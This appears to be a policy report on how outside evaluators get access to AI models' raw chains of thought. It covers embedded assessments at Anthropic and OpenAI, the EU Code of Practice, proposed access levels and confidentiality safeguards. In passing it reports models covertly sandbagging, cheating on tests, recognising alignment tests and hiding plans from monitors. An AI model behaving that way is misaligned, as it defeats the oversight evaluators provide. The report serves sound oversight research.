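- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact information, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions.
- At the highest level, which only METR is known to have, they get employee-like access and similar publication rights.

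Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. That access presumably includes raw reasoning, since those teams would need it. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest level of access and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Such material calls for caution, but Anthropic's right to approve what SecureBio publishes isn't limited to dangerous details. Until SecureBio moves up a level, readers can't be sure that Anthropic would let it publish a damaging conclusion.

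### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Apollo and Transluce have published detailed terms, which the table compares with Anthropic's terms for METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
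| Time | Since October 2026 | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for risk staff | Raw reasoning from a handful of models; selected tests; many old transcripts | Code, data, training records with available reasoning, and unfinished versions of models |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and, according to NDTV, architecture | Anything OpenAI declines to provide | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |
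| What the company can cut | Narrowly defined information | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information | Confidential information, including evidence |
| What the evaluator can say about cuts | It can publicly question them | It can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | It can explain how they affected its conclusions |

Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviors such as deception and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about such models. If Transluce found deception only in an unreleased model, the public wouldn't learn about it from Transluce's report. This gap is serious because examining models before release is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators.

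The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over redactions. At least one group outside OpenAI's management will therefore read the conclusions about unreleased models. But the committee is part of the foundation, so it can't replace an outside reader.

Six Apollo researchers embedded at OpenAI will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control, and whether models have tried to do so in tests or during internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds the question of whether OpenAI could detect reasoning relevant to such an attempt. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because the information is unflattering.

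Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule may keep rumors out of the report, but it could also delay a true account that only one employee is willing to give.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, looking for misbehavior that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, by contrast, will analyze models during training mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns.

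### Is this employee-like access?

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access, which supports his argument.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI first.

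Evaluators may learn less from raw reasoning if they cannot talk openly with the provider's staff. An employee may know that a strange phrase comes from a software fault, or that a set of transcripts leaves out the most troubling runs. An evaluator who has only the text might never find out.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. The first phase doesn't fulfill Altman's promise, but OpenAI may still fulfill it later.

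### What readers gain from text they can't see

Readers benefit even when only the evaluator sees the reasoning, because they no longer depend entirely on the developer's account of it. For example, OpenAI and AISI separately found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning much better than Sol could. If only OpenAI had reported this, readers would have had more reason to suspect that the result came from a quirk of its test.

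An institute with access to many models can also find trends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports, based on the institute's own tests of models before their release, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Ordinary customers, who get at most summaries, would have trouble establishing such a trend.

Readers can't check whether an evaluator interpreted a passage correctly. Suppose an agent writes, "This is probably a test, so it doesn't matter." One evaluator might take this as a reason for the agent's next action, and another might see a passing remark. Readers would need the surrounding text to decide for themselves, and METR's cuts to its GPT-5 report included longer extracts from the reasoning.

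The value of an evaluator's access also depends on whether the evaluator can tell readers that findings are missing. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20. If developers secretly block 10 of those 20 reports, readers will see 90 reports, 10 of which (11%) describe a serious problem. If the evaluators can say that developers blocked their findings, readers will know that 10 reports are missing and that the true rate may be as high as 20%.

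This is why a right to disclose that text was redacted is valuable even if the evaluator can't publish the text itself. OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce are better for readers in this respect than METR's arrangement for Sol, which relied on an informal understanding about what OpenAI would block. But an evaluator can't disclose that a developer withheld something it doesn't know exists.

### When the developer chooses its evaluator

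Choosing a lenient evaluator could bias the published results even if everyone involved is honest. Qualified evaluators can disagree about how seriously to take an ambiguous passage of reasoning. If a company repeatedly invites those who tend to find such passages harmless, readers will mostly see reassuring reports.

Besides choosing the organizations, OpenAI decides whether to approve the staff Transluce sends, which employees Apollo can talk to, and whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Each decision may have a legitimate security reason, but together they give OpenAI a lot of influence over who examines which evidence.

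Evaluators may also censor themselves to keep their access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood have been unusually open about this pressure, saying that their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report reflected concern that developers might stop inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. Concern about future access can therefore influence a report even when the company doesn't demand a change. METR and Redwood stand by their conclusions, and their disclosure doesn't show that they softened an important finding.

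There is also evidence that evaluators chosen by a developer will criticize it. METR published its findings on Sol's cheating, and AISI complained about OpenAI's restriction on monitors. Readers cannot tell from the published criticism whether the evaluators held back anything worse.

Evaluators' finances can affect their independence too. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favor, but the possibility of a future sale could still give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

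A developer can reduce these problems without publishing its models' reasoning. It could give the evaluator an index of every run and let the evaluator draw a random sample, so that the developer doesn't choose the transcripts. It could also give the same sample to two organizations and let them publish any disagreement. Transluce has promised to report what access it requests, what OpenAI approves or declines, and how this affects its conclusions, so readers will at least know if OpenAI refuses to share a particular set of transcripts.

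## What do laws and standards require providers to show evaluators?

Evaluators who have read raw reasoning could do so because developers voluntarily showed it to them. The European Union has come closest to requiring this. Its AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market.

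A provider can meet these obligations by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, whose rules on outside testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Providers can also comply with the Act in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so the Code's rules on access apply only to companies that sign it.

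### What the Code promises outside evaluators

Once a model is on the market, signatories have to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and the version with the fewest safety restrictions, along with each version's chains of thought, "if available".

The wording is looser for the full risk assessment before release. Signatories must give outside evaluators "adequate access", which includes chains of thought, activations and other technical details "as appropriate". The Code doesn't define "adequate", but it defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

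Whether an evaluator needs a model's reasoning depends on the test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write a working exploit can run the exploit. A provider would have more trouble justifying a refusal to share reasoning with an evaluator looking for sandbagging, since signatories also promise to minimize the risk that a model deceives its evaluators by sandbagging. But the provider could argue that reasoning isn't suitable for detecting sandbagging, because OpenAI's monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's covert sandbagging on one test. The evaluator could reply that only someone with the reasoning can check that figure.

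The Code doesn't define "chains-of-thought", so a provider might offer summaries instead. That would be hard to defend. Elsewhere, the drafters describe hidden chains of thought as "not transparent to third parties", which doesn't fit a summary that any customer can request. Signatories are also asked to interpret the Code's terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

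"If available" most naturally means "if the model generates a chain of thought". The drafters wrote "if it exists" about versions without safety training, so a provider could argue that "available" must mean something narrower. But if it meant "if the provider chooses to release it", the promise would not require the provider to release anything.

### When a provider can do without outside evaluators

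A signatory doesn't have to provide either kind of access if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider also must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk.

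Suppose a provider retrains a model, and the new version gets the same benchmark scores but is much better at hiding its plans from a monitor. The scores alone would allow an exemption, but the improvement in hiding plans probably rules it out, because the Code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk. However, the provider makes this judgment itself. It has to justify the exemption to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but an outside evaluator might never get the chance to look for the change.

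A provider can also skip outside evaluation before release if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Time, publication and the regulator

The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had three weeks (about 15 business days) with GPT-5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

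Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test a model on the market and publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. One rule is to respect the provider's disclosure procedure, which can't let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. By contrast, OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

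Before release, each signatory of the Code must send the AI Office a report that describes the access its outside evaluators had. The AI Office should therefore learn whether the evaluators read raw reasoning, but the public might not, since signatories publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The Code doesn't specify whether these samples must include the chain of thought.

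### The Commission's own powers

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act gives the Commission access to models independently of the Code. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the information it has requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine a provider that refuses access. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

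According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording doesn't mention reasoning but is probably broad enough to cover it. OpenAI has already given METR an API that returns raw reasoning, so a provider would struggle to argue that such access is technically impossible.

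The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the technical means by which providers must grant access. A draft would have let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. With the weights, the Commission could run the model and record its reasoning, even if the rules never mentioned reasoning.

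Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use these powers, so they don't help a university group that wants to check a benchmark result. They are also more useful for new tests than for past runs, because an API can return the reasoning from a run the Commission starts today but not the reasoning behind an incident six months ago. Signatories to the Code must keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, but this includes the raw reasoning only if the provider collected it.

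### Three levels of access

The Code leaves evaluators and providers to work out what "appropriate" means in each case. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, is similarly open-ended, requiring "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) quote this requirement in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and propose three levels of access that are more specific.

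| Level | Access to the model | Information provided, for example | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; chains of thought; versions from different points in training; a version without harmlessness training; safety filters on or off | The system prompt; a list of safeguards; brief statements about the developer's own results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
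| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling and the probabilities of output tokens | A detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients and full access to the safety filters | Full internal reports and transcripts; a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

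Charnock and colleagues place reasoning text at the lowest level of access, and their detailed list of access methods specifies that it should be raw. They count it as black-box access because the evaluator sees only text the model has generated, not the numbers inside the model. They argue that reasoning text can help evaluators distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit in ability.

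They believe AL1 is the minimum the Code requires. Under the Code, providers promise to share chains of thought with evaluators who test a model after release, and sharing the same text before release carries similar costs and security risks. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on extending the clearer promise to a stage where the Code requires providers to share reasoning only "as appropriate".

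Charnock and colleagues' description of AL1 as current "best practice" is more doubtful. Under the Code, best practice means what providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, and they acknowledge that evaluators' access has been inconsistent. They also caution that they relied on public information and that people can interpret the Code differently.

At AL1, evaluators can read the reasoning from tests they run themselves, but they get full transcripts of the developer's own tests only at AL3. An evaluator at AL1 could therefore look for cheating in a new run but couldn't check whether the developer had missed cheating in its own earlier runs.

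An evaluator would need permission to turn a model's reasoning off or edit it to test whether the model relied on that text, and none of the levels lists this permission. Apollo's minimum request for white-box access would also span three levels, because raw reasoning and a less restricted model belong to AL1, fine-tuning to AL2, and activations to AL3.

### Audits in the United States

In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, but a duty to be audited doesn't necessarily give the auditor access to a model's reasoning. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety policy by reading documents and interviewing staff, without seeing any chains of thought. To guarantee access, a law would have to name reasoning text or let auditors demand whatever evidence they consider necessary. The same test applies to New York's RAISE Act and to California's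 SB 813 and AB 1405. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it wouldn't give evaluators a legal right to the text even if it promised access.

### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says the company shares reasoning traces with evaluators who need them to look for deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness. METR and Apollo have had such access since GPT-5.

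In one of the playbook's examples, Apollo created a test in which GPT-5.5 understood that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn skills. The model still answered correctly, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging. But when Apollo read the reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it recognized the test, and someone with only the scores would have had no reason to consider this.

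The three purposes in OpenAI's policy don't cover some questions that raw reasoning can help answer, such as whether a correct answer was lucky or why a model failed. They also don't cover contamination, although OpenAI used GPT-5.2's remark about Django versions as evidence of it. An evaluator who can't explain a strange failure would have to present it as suspected sandbagging to fit the policy, or hope that OpenAI interprets the policy generously.

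Even an evaluator with one of the three purposes may not get everything it needs. A few months later, for example, Apollo had Astra's reasoning but not Sol's.

The playbook also lists what future standards should require in evaluation reports, including the reasoning setting, the harness, the budget and how the evaluator checked for cheating, contamination, sandbagging and evaluation awareness. The list doesn't include whether the evaluator had raw reasoning, summaries or neither. An evaluator could therefore follow the list and report finding no evaluation awareness without making clear that it had searched only the model's answers.

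### A standing right to the raw text

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose five disclosures about how well outsiders and monitors can rely on a model's reasoning. As part of this proposal, they want qualified third parties to get "raw, unsummarised reasoning traces" through an API, whatever question those parties are investigating. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and gave all three the same marks.

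| Disclosure | What the developer would provide | Mark for each company |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified third parties | Partial |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer | Partial |
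| Detection | The share of harmful behavior that gets past the monitoring system | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions | Full |

The researchers chose the five disclosures from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how informative and how feasible the disclosure would be. Access to the reasoning got 22 points out of 25, the highest total. The exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight, because the scores are the researchers' own judgments and they defined only the ends of each scale. But the case for ranking access first is stronger than its score suggests, since outsiders need it to check the other four.

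This also limits what readers can conclude from the full marks for uplift. All three companies publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to the reasoning, but they use different tasks and methods. An outsider cannot compare the figures directly or rerun the tests.

A company might get a "Partial" mark for testing only one kind of task, for publishing results in a research paper instead of a system card, or for sharing summaries instead of raw text. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the mark which company would let it read a chain of thought.

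Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will make companies reluctant to let monitorability decline, but they note that OpenAI released Astra after reporting a substantial decline. They also describe a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and others for developers to report a model's "opaque serial depth", the longest computation it can do without writing an interpretable step, and for an outside party to verify the figure. The figure would help readers judge how much a model might be doing without writing anything down, and a developer could publish it without showing anyone the model's reasoning.

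### Protecting trade secrets and test questions

The main objection to wider access is that it endangers the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator could leak confidential material or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. A version of the model without safety restrictions could also help a malicious evaluator plan an attack. For reasoning text, the obvious danger is that a rival obtains it and trains a model on it.

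Evaluators also need to protect their private test questions. A raw chain of thought makes this harder because it can contain those questions along with the provider's secrets. In the earlier example, the line "Multiples of 3 up to 100: 33" reveals part of the question as well as the model's method. Deleting the question from the provider's logs would do little to protect it if the provider kept the reasoning.

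Under the Code, signatories promise not to undermine a pre-release evaluation by storing or analyzing its inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission. After release, they may use the results to assess and reduce risk, but they promise not to train on the tests without permission. An evaluator would struggle to notice a breach of either promise, since a later rise in scores could have other causes.

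Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical safeguards meant to protect both the evaluators and the developer's data during remote evaluations. The simplest is an API that lets evaluators study a model without receiving its weights. Charnock and colleagues add ordinary measures from other industries, including temporary accounts, logs of which files someone opened, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. They think companies can already provide AL2 with measures like these. If so, companies could share raw reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues put at AL1, without new technology.

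A secure enclave offers stronger protection. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer could load the model and the evaluator its questions, and only results both had approved would leave the enclave. All parties currently have to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient for long evaluations.

An enclave works well if the result is a score, but an evaluator who wants to read the reasoning needs the text to leave. The evaluator could instead put its own monitor inside and receive only the number of runs the monitor flagged. This might have helped the UK AI Security Institute when OpenAI let it process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The evaluator could then estimate the true rate of misconduct from

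true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the monitor flags 475 of 10,000 runs, catches 99.3% of real cases and wrongly flags 3.8% of the others, the rates METR measured for its clue detector. The estimated true rate is then (0.0475 − 0.038) / (0.993 − 0.038), or about 1%. But if the false alarm rate for this model were 4.5%, the true rate would be only about 0.3%. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged runs to find out which false alarm rate is right, so at least some of the text would have to leave the enclave.

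A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a computation correctly without revealing the data they used. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a score came from the model it released rather than a special version for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. Even a perfect proof would show only that the model generated a given chain of thought, not that the model relied on it.
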